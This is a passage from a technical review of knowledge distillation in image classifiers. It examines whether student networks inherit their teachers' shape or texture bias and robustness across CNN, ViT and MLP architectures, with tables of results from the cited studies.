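If the teacher gives the correct class a probability r and the most likely wrong class a probability w, the wrong class has the highest probability in the combined training target when α(1 + w − r) is greater than 1. Since w − r cannot exceed 1, this never happens when the weight α is 0.5 or less. When α is 0.9, it happens whenever w exceeds r by more than about 0.11. A student trained with a low weight can therefore learn how the teacher ranks the other classes without copying its wrong answers, while one trained with a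 high weight has to copy most of them.

This is a simplification, because the experiments used temperatures of 3 and 4 and no student fits its targets perfectly. It accounts well for the stylised teacher's student, which lost nothing at the lower weight and nearly 9 points at the higher one, but not for the event students, which lost between 3 and 13 points at a weight of only 0.2. Those students may have fitted their two targets poorly because the targets often conflicted, or the features they learned from the event teacher may have been less useful for photographs.

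A student can inherit a teacher's tendency and still become more accurate. In the colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues, the teacher was 75.3% accurate, and its student closed half of the gap in colour sensitivity while the student's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 71.0%. In another test, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on random crops taught students that were trained only on centred images. The students trained by output distillation assigned the same class to two small crops of the same photograph 56% of the time, compared with 50% for independent students, and their accuracy rose from 64.8% to 68.8%.

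In both cases the teacher was more accurate than the independent student. But the stylised teacher was about 10 points less accurate than its student would have been alone, and the event teacher's 48% on recordings was far below the 74% that an independent ResNet-34 reaches on photographs. The loss is therefore more likely to come from these teachers' low accuracy than from their preference for shape. However, texture is useful for many ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, so a student that did not use it at all would probably lose some accuracy under any teacher.

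A shape-biased teacher that was also accurate would separate the two explanations. Kihara and colleagues trained a network that comes close to this, using a mixture of ordinary and stylised images and no teacher. Its shape bias was 0.428 and its accuracy was 72.2%, only 1.7 points below the independent student's. They used it for comparison and did not distil from it. Its results also show that someone who already has stylised images can get more shape bias, with less loss of accuracy, by training on them directly than by distilling from the event teacher, although the cue-conflict test favours a network that has seen stylised images.

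### Students more shape-biased than their teachers

A distilled student can also gain shape bias that its teacher lacks. In *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022) distilled ViTs from two ViT teachers, CLIP and MAE. CLIP had learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and MAE had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

MaskDistill is a form of feature distillation in which the teacher receives the whole image, but about 40% of the student's patches are hidden. The student is trained to predict the teacher's features at the hidden positions. The researchers who proposed it then trained the networks further on ImageNet with labels and compared their shape bias on stylised images.

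Both students classified by shape more often than their teachers, according to the plotted averages. They were also slightly more accurate, with CLIP's student reaching 85.0% to its teacher's 84.9% and MAE's student reaching 84.3% to its teacher's 83.6%. Imitation alone can explain why a student would match its teacher's shape bias but not why it would exceed it, so the extra preference probably has another source. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the hidden patches. A student trained to infer the hidden parts of an image from the visible ones may learn more about how an object's parts fit together.

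The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The researchers also trained students with no patches hidden, and these were 85.3% accurate after 300 rounds of training, compared with 85.0% for students trained with hidden patches. But the comparison of shape bias includes neither those students nor an independent ViT, so it can't separate the effects of the teacher, the hidden patches and the student's own architecture. The MAE result complicates the explanation further, because that teacher had also learned from images with hidden patches and its student still scored higher.

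### Teachers trained to ignore a shortcut

Stylised images and event recordings both weaken a misleading cue in the teacher's training data. Other training methods make a network rely less on such a cue without altering the images. One method retrains only the network's last layer on data in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* tests whether the benefits of these methods remain after distillation.

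The study's image experiments use two datasets, neither of which involves texture. In the first, networks must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the misleading cue. In the second, they must tell land birds from water birds, and the background is the misleading cue. The researchers used ResNets and ViTs in five sizes and repeated each experiment three times. They measured accuracy on the group of images where a network did worst, which for the birds would typically be one with an unusual background.

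The independent students trained with the same methods, so the comparison measures the teacher's effect on a student already learning to avoid the misleading cue. On the image datasets, the distilled students were usually a point or two more accurate overall than the independent ones, but they did worse on the hardest group in 13 of the 15 combinations of teacher and student size. The largest loss, 7.5 points, occurred with the second-largest teacher and the smallest student. When teacher and student were the same size, the loss was at most 2.3 points.

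This result is compatible with the one from the stylised teacher. Nothing in the independent ResNet-18's training discouraged it from using texture, so even an imperfect teacher could move it towards shape. A student whose own training already works against a shortcut has less to gain from distillation. Distillation may even make it rely on the shortcut more, because its teacher still uses the shortcut to some extent and the soft labels reflect that.

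The study also tried three ways of improving the transfer. After ordinary distillation, teachers and students differed by an average of 7.3 points on unfamiliar data across the text and image datasets. The difference fell to 6.5 points when the student started from the teacher's weights, and to 5.9 when the researchers distilled through a series of gradually smaller networks. It fell furthest, to 5.4 points, with better training data, which for images meant equal numbers from every group. However, both teacher and student used the better data, so some of that improvement may be unrelated to imitation.

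As in the two-cue example, balanced data should help because it stops the student from matching its teacher by using the wrong cue. For shape and texture, this would mean distilling the stylised teacher on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images. The independent student would need the same mixture, because a network learns to use shape from the labels of stylised images even without a teacher.

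## Teachers and students with different architectures

The stylised and event teachers were CNNs that learned to rely on shape from their training images, and their students were also CNNs. Vision transformers often rely on shape more than CNNs do, even when both are trained on ordinary photographs. If this stronger shape bias comes from the transformer's architecture, a CNN student might be unable to learn it.

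Architecture explains only part of the difference in shape bias. In *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), ResNet-50s had much lower shape bias than small ViTs across several kinds of augmentation, but the augmentation and the loss also changed the scores within each architecture. Training can have an even larger effect. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 59.8% for a large CLIP ViT and 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is lower than that of AlexNet, an early CNN.

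### A vision transformer teaching a ResNet

Ojha and colleagues distilled a ViT into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The ViT works on patches of 32 by 32 pixels and had seen only unstylised photographs. The student scores are averages of two runs:

| Network | Distillation weight | Label weight | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent student | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 70.0% |
| Output distillation | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 70.4% |
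| Feature distillation | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 70.6% |
| Contrastive distillation | 0.2 | 1 | 0.21 | 70.6% |
| ViT teacher | – | – | 0.615 | 75.9% |

The distilled students were slightly more accurate than the independent one, but their shape bias hardly changed. Ojha and colleagues suggest that current distillation methods cannot overcome the differences between transformers and CNNs.

The low distillation weight is another possible explanation. In output distillation, the teacher's soft labels counted for only a fifth as much as the true labels. At a similarly low weight, even the stylised teacher, a CNN like its student, raised shape bias only to 0.26. Ojha and colleagues did not try the ViT at a high weight, so their experiment can't separate the effects of architecture and weight.

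A rough calculation suggests that the weight isn't the whole explanation. The stylised teacher's low-weight student closed 8% of the gap to its teacher. If the ViT's student had done the same, its shape bias would have been about 0.24, but it was 0.20, and scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. A shortfall of 0.04 is weak evidence, though, and the ViT was much more accurate than the stylised teacher. A more accurate teacher disagrees with the labels less often, so the ViT's soft labels may have had less effect on the student.

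Feature distillation had a better chance here than with the stylised teacher, whose student imitated only a middle layer. The ViT's student used its last block of filters to imitate the teacher's last layer, and its shape bias still reached only 0.22. However, a ViT of this type classifies from an extra vector that belongs to no patch, and the student did not imitate that vector. Ojha and colleagues dropped it so that the other 49 would fit the ResNet's 7 by 7 grid.

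Stronger evidence that architecture matters comes from adversarial images. The researchers used each teacher's gradients to make tiny changes to 5,000 photographs, kept the altered images that fooled the teacher, and tested ResNet-18 students on them. A student that has inherited its teacher's specific weaknesses should misclassify more of these images than an independent student does.

| Teacher | Distillation weight : label weight | Images that fooled the independent student | Images that fooled the student of output distillation |
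|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 : 0.5 | 44.2% | 52.0% |
| VGG-19 | 0.1 : 0.9 | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| ViT | 0.2 : 1.0 | 21.9% | 21.6% |

The VGG-19 teacher passed on some of its weaknesses at an even lower relative weight than the ViT's, so a low weight does not always prevent transfer. But weakness to adversarial images may transfer under different conditions from shape bias. Distilling the ViT again at a high weight, alongside a CNN teacher with similar accuracy and shape bias, could settle the question for shape bias.

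Results with Swin-Tiny, another transformer, were similar. A ResNet-18 distilled from it gave a photograph and a strongly recoloured copy the same class 62.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the independent student. With the colour-trained ResNet-50 as teacher, the figure was 75.3%. But the two teachers were trained differently, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

### Different features behind similar outputs

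Ojha and colleagues also compared the features inside teachers and students, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, they took a layer's features for 100 photographs and calculated how similar the features were for every pair of photographs. This gives one table of similarities per network, K and L. After centring the tables, the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

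The measure is 1 if the similarities between photographs are the same in both networks, up to a constant factor, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The two layers can have different sizes, so the measure is suitable for comparing architectures.

The researchers compared seven layers of each network. When a ResNet-50 taught a ResNet-18, the student's features became more like the teacher's at corresponding layers, and output distillation had a larger effect than feature distillation. When Swin-Tiny taught a ResNet-18, the similarity scores were low and about the same for the distilled and independent students, except at the output layer, which the distilled student was trained to match. The distilled student still became more accurate, so it had learned something from the teacher without learning to process images in the same way.

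We would expect this result if the student had found its own way to reproduce the teacher's outputs on ordinary photographs, as in the two-cue example. It doesn't prove that the two networks used different cues, since both could respond to outlines but represent them differently. The paper's list of loss weights also omits the Swin and ResNet pairing, so a low weight could again partly explain the result.

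### Accuracy on repainted photographs

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) distilled a transformer into a CNN and a CNN into a transformer. The transformer was DeiT-S, a small ViT whose training recipe needs no data beyond ImageNet, and the CNN was a ResNet-50 of similar size. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, which avoids one of the complications in the ViT experiment. All four networks in the table trained for 100 epochs with the DeiT recipe. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult.

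| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S alone | 76.8% | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 alone | 76.3% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S distilled from ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 11.9% |

Bai and colleagues found that on Stylized-ImageNet, the ResNet-50 student still scored 3.2 points below its DeiT-S teacher, while the DeiT-S student scored 3.7 points above its ResNet-50 teacher. They conclude that the transformer's robustness comes from its architecture and that distillation cannot transfer that robustness to a ResNet.

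The distilled students were closer to their teachers in robustness than the independent students were. On Stylized-ImageNet, distillation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 8.2% to 9.8%, which closed a third of the 4.8-point gap to its teacher. DeiT-S lost 1.1 points, which closed 23% of the gap to its less robust teacher. On ImageNet-A, distillation closed 9% of the gap for the ResNet-50 and 17% for DeiT-S. Some robustness seems to have transferred, but a better training recipe helped more. A ResNet-50 trained without a teacher, using a different optimiser and only two of DeiT's three main augmentations, reached 10.8% on Stylized-ImageNet.

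Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet does not measure shape bias. An answer on a cue-conflict image can show that the network relied on texture, but the textures in Stylized-ImageNet's repainted photographs belong to no class, so a wrong answer there does not reveal which cue caused it. A student's accuracy might rise from 8% to 10% because it recognises more outlines, because painted surfaces disturb it less, or because it has learned to use small details that survive repainting. Its shape bias need not change, since the ratio stays the same if shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images rise in proportion.

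A follow-up with more CNNs found less transfer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, distilled DeiT-S into four CNNs that differ in how they arrange the layers within each block. Training lasted 300 epochs, and the teacher's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was 16.2%. The researchers also redesigned each CNN in three ways. Its first layer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as a ViT does, its later filters are much larger, and its blocks contain fewer activation and normalisation layers. The table gives accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet:

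| Block design | Original CNN alone | Original CNN distilled | Redesigned CNN alone | Redesigned CNN distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 10.6% | 10.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Inverted | 10.8% | 11.0% | 19.5% | 19.4% |
| Inverted, spatial filter first | 12.9% | 14.1% | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| Inverted, spatial filter last | 12.1% | 12.3% | 19.3% | 18.9% |

Distillation improved the original CNNs by an average of 0.3 points, about 7% of their 4.6-point gap to the teacher, and one network accounts for most of that gain. The ResNet-50 closed a third of the gap, which therefore looks unusually high. The redesigned CNNs were already more robust than DeiT-S, and distilling from it did not lower their average, which was 19.4% alone and 19.5% after distillation.

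A student's own design thus mattered far more than its teacher. Cutting the image into patches alone raised the depth-wise CNN from 10.6% to 17.0%. The redesigned networks have no self-attention, so this kind of robustness doesn't require it. "Transformer" and "CNN" may also be the wrong categories for predicting what a student can inherit. A CNN that cuts images into patches might be a better student for a shape-biased ViT than a ResNet-18 would, but testing that would require cue-conflict scores, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

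### Convolutional teachers and more flexible students

A student can adopt a teacher's behaviour only if its architecture can produce it. Distilling from a CNN into a more flexible network may therefore be easier than the reverse. The most flexible case is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A CNN is equivalent to an MLP with most weights fixed at zero and the rest repeated at every position. An MLP could therefore learn to behave like a CNN, but its design does not favour this.

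Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, trained both kinds of network on handwritten digits and tested them on digits that had changed size or position. The students learned from soft labels alone, so a low distillation weight cannot have limited the transfer. The figures are averages of four runs:

| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Shifted digits |
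|---|---|---|---|
| MLP alone | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| MLP with an MLP teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| MLP with a CNN teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| CNN alone | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |

With a CNN teacher, the MLP closed 65% of the gap on resized digits and 23% on shifted ones. Some of this improvement would have occurred with any teacher. An MLP teacher, which has no convolutional biases to pass on, produced about 40% of the gain on resized digits and 16% of the gain on shifted ones. The rest of the gain is better evidence that the student learned something specific to CNNs.

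Distillation in the reverse direction, from an MLP to a CNN, had almost no effect, and the CNN still classified 97.6% of the shifted digits correctly. A CNN applies the same filters at every position and pools the results, so much of its tolerance of shifts is built into its architecture, regardless of the teacher.

Abnar and colleagues also used sentences to test how transfer varies with the similarity of the two architectures. The models had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The teacher was an LSTM, which reads one word at a time, and its accuracy was 97.7%. With distillation, an ordinary transformer improved from 95.4% to 96.0%, closing about a quarter of the gap. A transformer that could look only at earlier words closed 62% of its gap, and one that also applied the same layer repeatedly, somewhat as an LSTM does, closed 73%. This supports the idea that architectural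 differences hinder distillation, although the last two students had only 1.3 and 0.8 points to gain.

Vision transformers resemble MLPs in that they can also imitate convolution. If a self-attention layer has nine heads and information about relative positions, each head can attend to one fixed neighbour, and together they can reproduce a 3 by 3 filter. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, examined whether a CNN teacher moves a DeiT-S in that direction. They measured how far each patch looks for information:

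nonlocality = (1 / L) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ × distance between patches i and j

L is the number of patches, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j. A low value means patches get information mostly from their neighbours, as in a CNN.

During ordinary training, nonlocality fell in the first few epochs and later rose again in the upper layers. With a CNN teacher, it fell similarly but rose less, so the finished network was more local. Its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 79.8% without distillation. The effect on the student's attention is more surprising because the student learned from the teacher's top answer for each image rather than from soft labels.

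d'Ascoli and colleagues take this as evidence that the teacher's locality passed to the student. They did not try a transformer teacher, however, so the change might be a general effect of distillation. They also built a ViT whose attention starts out like a set of convolutional filters, and it gained less from the same kind of distillation, 0.7 points against 1.2 for a larger DeiT. They suggest that the teacher's convolutional bias was redundant for a student that already had one.

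Distilling a CNN's features may transfer more of its spatial behaviour than distilling its class probabilities. A CNN stores its features in a grid, where neighbouring cells describe neighbouring parts of the image. Class probabilities have no such grid, and some forms of feature distillation remove it by averaging. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) argues that this does little harm to a CNN student, whose own filters restore the spatial structure, but that a ViT trained on few images cannot recover it.

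To test this, they distilled a ResNet-56 into the smallest DeiT on several small datasets. The table gives the gain in percentage points over an independent student for eight distillation methods, grouped by how much of the grid they keep:

| Grid information kept | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None (three methods, including output and contrastive distillation) | 2.7 to 4.0 | −3.7 to −1.0 |
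| Part (two methods) | 10.6 | 4.6 to 11.8 |
| All (three methods) | 12.3 to 17.3 | 17.0 to 20.3 |

The largest gains came from the paper's own method, which maps the student's patch features onto the teacher's grid and compares them with the teacher's features at each position. On CIFAR-100 the student reached 82.4% and its teacher 70.4%, so the student can't simply have copied the teacher's answers.

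Choi and colleagues then shuffled the cells of the teacher's grid, using the same random order for every image. This kept the features but put them in the wrong places, and the gain fell from 17.3 points to 3.3, about what the methods that discard the grid achieved. Some of the drop may have occurred because shuffling also makes the task harder, since each patch now has to predict the features of an unrelated part of the image.

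The student's features also became more stable when the image was shifted, resized or rotated, approaching the stability of a CNN's. But its attention became broader, while that of the CNN-taught DeiT-S that d'Ascoli and colleagues studied became more local. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since Choi and colleagues measured attention in networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, where the independent DeiT's attention was already narrow. How broad a student's attention is does not reliably show how much the student has come to resemble a CNN.

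A ViT could also learn how a CNN handles positions without learning to prefer texture, since the two are separable even in CNNs, as the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet shows. Cue-conflict scores are therefore more direct evidence of texture preference. *OOD Generalization using Confidence Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports them for a small ViT, whose shape bias was 0.59 when trained alone and 0.36 when distilled from a VGG-16.

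## Students with more than one source of guidance

A student that learns from both labels and a shape-biased teacher through a single output has to compromise wherever the two disagree. With the stylised and event teachers, this compromise reduced accuracy. Several designs add a second output, a partner network or a second teacher to try to avoid this loss. In principle, one network could have one output that favours shape and another that favours texture. If its features encode both the shape evidence s and the texture evidence t from the two-cue example, the first output can compute 3s + t and the second s + 3t.

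### A separate output for shape

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) used DeiT to build a student guided by both labels and a teacher. DeiT classifies an image from its class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches. The distillation version has a second token, whose output learns to match a teacher's. Naseer and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet as the teacher and called the second token the shape token. The labels train the class output and the teacher trains the shape output, but both tokens go through the same layers.

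For comparison, they also trained DeiTs directly on Stylized-ImageNet, without a teacher:

| Network | Output | Accuracy on ImageNet | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (tiny), trained on stylised images | Class | 40.5% | 0.87 |
| DeiT-T, distilled | Class | 71.8% | 0.35 |
| DeiT-T, distilled | Shape | 63.4% | 0.44 |
| DeiT-S (small), trained on stylised images | Class | 52.5% | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Class | 75.3% | 0.39 |
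| DeiT-S, distilled | Shape | 67.7% | 0.47 |

The distilled students were far more accurate than the DeiTs trained on stylised images, but they had lost most of the preference for shape. Even the shape output of DeiT-S had a shape bias of only 0.47, compared with about 0.81 for its teacher. The same trade-off appears within the student, where using the shape output instead of the class output raises shape bias by 0.08 but lowers accuracy by 7.6 points.

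The table has no DeiT trained on ordinary photographs without a teacher, so it can't show how far distillation moved either output. Ordinary DeiTs already prefer shape more than a ResNet-50 does, so some or all of the 0.47 may come from the architecture. *Co-advise* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2021) provides a rough baseline for accuracy: 79.8% for a DeiT-S trained on labels alone and 72.2% for the tiny version. The class outputs of the distilled students were 4.5 and 0.4 points lower, respectively. If the training was otherwise similar, a separate output did not fully protect the DeiT-S student from its teacher's mistakes.

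Naseer and colleagues argue that the two tokens hold different features. They measured a cosine similarity between the tokens of 0.35 in the tiny student and 0.68 in the small one, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 in DeiTs with an ordinary teacher. A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But a stylised teacher gets about 40% of ordinary photographs wrong, so its answers differ from the labels much more often than an ordinary teacher's do. That alone would make the tokens less similar, whatever cues they use. The similarity is also a poor guide to cue preference, because it was nearly twice as high in the small student as in the tiny one, although the gap in shape bias between the outputs was about the same in both.

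Another of their measurements suggests that the teacher influenced both outputs. They turned each token's attention into a mask of the object and compared it with a hand-drawn one, dividing the overlap by the combined area. An ordinary DeiT-S scored 29.2%. In the distilled DeiT-S, the class token scored 42.0% and the shape token 42.4%, even though the class token's output was trained only on the labels. Comparing these scores with those of a student distilled from an ordinary teacher would show whether the increase came from the teacher's shape bias or from distillation in general.

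### Separate outputs for two teachers

Ren and colleagues added a third token to a small transformer so that it could learn from two teachers. The teachers were a ResNet-18, which uses convolution, and a RedNet-26, which uses involution instead. A convolution applies the same filters at every position but different ones to each channel of features, whereas an involution uses a different filter at each position and shares it across channels. Ren and colleagues believe that convolutional networks tend to learn texture and involutional networks tend to learn structure, but they did not measure shape bias.

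They compared a single output, which had to match the labels and the teachers together, with separate outputs on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

| Teachers | Single output | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 81.9% | 86.5% |
| RedNet-26 | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-18 and RedNet-26 | 83.5% | 88.0% |

One teacher hardly helped a student with a single output. Most of the improvement came from separating the teacher from the labels, which added more than four points even with only one teacher. The difference between the two teachers mattered less, since a student with two ResNet-18 teachers reached 87.2%, within a point of the student with mixed teachers.

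The outputs specialised only partly. Ren and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each output and each teacher. The involution output was much closer to the RedNet (0.154) than the convolution output was (0.290). But the two outputs were almost equally close to the ResNet (0.254 and 0.255), even though the convolution output should have specialised in it.

### Two networks that guide each other

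In *InBiaseD* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2022), the separation is between two complete networks. One receives ordinary photographs. The other receives edge images, which a Sobel filter produces by measuring how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, horizontally and vertically. Neither is a finished teacher. They train together from the start, each with its own version of this loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × KL divergence between the outputs + γ × squared difference between the features

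After training, Gowda and colleagues keep only the photograph network, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower than usual. They also trained pairs in which both networks received photographs, to measure how much a partner helps without edges. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18 was 62.2% accurate when trained alone, 64.1% with a photograph partner, and 65.7% with an edge partner. The shape-aware partner therefore raised accuracy on ordinary images, but a photograph partner produced more than half of the same gain.

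The shortcut tests separate the two kinds of partner much better. In one, Gowda and colleagues used a method from Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, and gave every training photograph a tint that revealed its class, but left the test photographs untinted. In similar tests, the colour of a handwritten digit, its background or both revealed the class during training but was random during testing. In the last test, models had to tell men from women after training only on blonde women and men with other hair colours.

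| Misleading cue | Photograph network alone | With a photograph partner | With an edge partner | The edge partner itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tint of the photograph | 14.7% | 13.7% | 57.3% | 65.9% |
| Colour of the digit | 9.9% | 9.9% | 57.3% | 65.3% |
| Colour of the background | 9.9% | 10.3% | 33.8% | 65.6% |
| Colour of both | 12.4% | 13.2% | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Hair colour | 66.1% | 68.4% | 71.8% | 54.2% |

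With the edge partner, the photograph network closed 83% of the gap between the two networks on the tinted photographs, even though the tint identified the class of every training image. The labels did not penalise the network for using the tint, but the partner's outputs and features did, because they varied with the edges and depended very little on colour. The effect weakened as the shortcut grew stronger, and when the digit and its background were both coloured, the photograph network closed only 17% of the gap.

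The photograph network also influenced the edge network. On the tinted set, an edge network trained alone was 77.8% accurate, about 12 points better than one trained with a photograph network. In the hair-colour test, the photograph network ended up far more accurate than its partner, so it can't simply have copied the partner's answers.

Colour is not texture, however, and the evidence on texture is weaker. Gowda and colleagues repainted Tiny ImageNet photographs in four styles at ten strengths. The network with an edge partner was more accurate at every strength, but it was also more accurate on the original photographs. Relative to that starting point, its advantage nearly disappears:

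| Strength of repainting | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with an edge partner | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47.3% | 48.6% | 76% and 74% |
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 23.2% | 33% and 35% |
| 1.0 | 5.6% | 7.2% | 9% and 11% |

This test included no network with a photograph partner and no cue-conflict images. Kihara and colleagues' results give some reason not to assume a large change in shape bias, since their edge-map teacher raised its student's score only a little. Another of their teachers learned from the differences between two slightly shifted greyscale copies of a photograph, which also emphasise contours. Its student recognised fewer sketches than the independent student did (20.5% against 23.7%), so edge-like input to a teacher doesn't guarantee that the student gets better at shape.

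*LSFSL*, a follow-up by Padmanabhan, Gowda and colleagues, tests the terms of the loss separately. It uses the same pairing for few-shot learning, in which a network sorts images into five new classes after seeing one example of each. A network trained on labels alone was 62.0% accurate. Matching only the outputs raised this to 63.9%, matching only the features to 63.4%, and matching both to 64.7%. Matching the outputs only from the edge network to the photograph network worked as well as matching them in both directions. These differences are only a little larger than the variation between runs, but they suggest that a fixed edge teacher might provide most of the benefit of a partner network.

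### Two teachers and one output

Abdullah Hashmat's *OOD Generalization using Confidence Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* is the only one of these studies that combines a texture-biased and a shape-biased teacher and reports cue-conflict scores. The teachers were a VGG-16 (shape bias 0.14) and a ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer (shape bias 0.64). The student was a ViT-Small with a single output, and its loss weighted the labels and the combined teachers equally.

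For each image, Hashmat measures how confident each teacher is, as 1 divided by the entropy of its probabilities. The method standardises the two confidences by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives a value z for each teacher. It then mixes the teachers' logits with these weights:

weight = exp(1.5z) / (sum of exp(1.5z) over the teachers)

With only two teachers, this formula standardises any two different confidence scores to +1 and −1, however close they are. The more confident teacher therefore gets a weight of e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^−1.5), or 95%, on virtually every image (89% if the program uses the sample standard deviation). As a result, the method mostly switches between the teachers rather than blending them, and a tiny difference in confidence is enough to decide which one the student imitates.

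The table gives accuracy on 16 broad ImageNet categories, and on edge maps and stylised versions of the images:

| ViT-Small student | Shape bias | Photographs | Edge maps | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.59 | 82.1% | 47.3% | 22.6% |
| VGG-16 teacher | 0.36 | 61.2% | 17.3% | 29.1% |
| ViT-B teacher | 0.59 | 67.5% | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.49 | 64.1% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
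| Both, weighted equally | – | 43.2% | 7.1% | 11.4% |

Compared with the network in the first row, the student had a lower shape bias when taught by the VGG-16 and the same shape bias when taught by the ViT-B. But that network is not a suitable independent student, because it was pretrained on the whole of ImageNet and was 15 to 21 points more accurate on photographs than the students with one teacher or with confidence weighting. The study describes the student used for distillation as "initially untrained" in one place and implies in another that all its ImageNet models were pretrained. If the student started from scratch, it had only two epochs on labels and eight with the teachers. If it started from pretrained weights, the distillation stage may have damaged them, because its learning rate was ten times as high as in the stage before. Either way, the drop in shape bias could partly reflect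 poor training. The right control would be a ViT-Small trained for the same ten epochs on labels alone.

A comparison between the distilled students is safer, since they seem to have had the same training apart from the teacher. The students of VGG-16 and ViT-B differ by 0.23 in shape bias and their teachers by 0.50, so the difference between the students is about 46% of the difference between the teachers. This is good evidence that the choice of teacher affected the student's shape bias, even across architectures, although it appears to rest on one run per setting.

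In Hashmat's experiment, the student trained with two equally weighted teachers was less accurate than either single-teacher student, and on edge maps it was barely better than guessing among 16 categories. Hashmat concludes from this that two teachers work because of confidence weighting, but a fault in training seems a more likely cause of the poor results than averaging. Averaging two good teachers should not produce such a weak student, and in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, two equally weighted teachers raised a single-output student's accuracy.

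The student trained with confidence weighting did about as well as the ViT-B's student on edge maps and about as well as the VGG-16's student on stylised images. A simple compromise between the teachers would have scored halfway between those two students on both tests, so it may have learned something useful from each teacher. The stylised-image test may not measure texture, though, since a texture-biased network has no obvious reason to do better on it.

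### Merged or stored apart?

A shape bias of 0.49 could come from a student that combines both cues on every image, or from one that follows the shape teacher on some images and the texture teacher on others. The score can't distinguish them, as the two-cue example shows. If the teachers' logits are 3s + t and s + 3t, a picture with a clear cat shape and slightly weaker elephant texture (s = 1, t = −0.8) gives logits of 2.2 and −1.4. A student that learned the teachers' average gives 0.4, or a 60% probability of "cat". A student that learned to switch, with 95% of the weight on the shape teacher and 5% on the texture teacher, gives about 2.0, or an 88% probability of "cat". Both students answer by whichever cue is stronger, so they have the same shape bias and differ only in confidence.

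Jain and colleagues studied how two networks with different preferences change when they learn from each other. One took Sobel edges as input, and the other was a BagNet, which can use only small windows of the image. Both were first trained on 100 labelled images per class from CIFAR-10. Over several rounds, each network then labelled the unlabelled images it was most confident about, and both trained on the pooled labels. At first, the correlation between which test images the two networks got right was only 0.17, compared with 0.60 for two ordinary networks. It rose as they learned from each other, but levelled off below the value for two ordinary networks trained in the same way, because their different inputs and architectures preserved some of the difference. When each network learned only from its own labels, the correlation stayed fairly low.

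Jain and colleagues also trained a single ordinary network from scratch on the pooled labels. It was 74.3% accurate, compared with 65.1% for a network trained on labels from two ordinary networks. The images it classified correctly overlapped well with those that each of its sources classified correctly. A single network with one output can evidently learn what a shape-biased and a texture-biased network have each learned.

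Students therefore usually seem to merge the two biases, keeping them separate only as far as their design requires. Separate networks with different inputs do this best. Separate outputs on shared layers do it weakly, if a difference of 0.08 in shape bias is typical. That average could hide larger differences on individual images, which the cue-conflict images could reveal. If the shape token really stores a separate bias, the student's two outputs should disagree on many of these images, with one classifying an image as "cat" and the other as "elephant".

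## Do distilled students repeat their teachers' errors?

On a simple task, a student can copy almost all of its teacher's errors. Stanton and colleagues trained a small CNN on only 200 handwritten digits, so it misread about 15% of the test digits. They then trained students with the same architecture to imitate it, without true labels, on 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 more images of handwriting. With enough of these images, teacher and student gave the same answer on more than 99% of the test digits, so the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes.

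Matching the teacher is much harder on photographs. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, again with soft labels only, the student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 generated images to the transfer data. A lack of capacity can't explain the disagreement, because a student with the teacher's exact weights would have agreed on every image.

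Agreement was somewhat higher on ImageNet. Each student in this table is a ResNet-50, and the larger teachers average the probabilities of several ResNet-50s:

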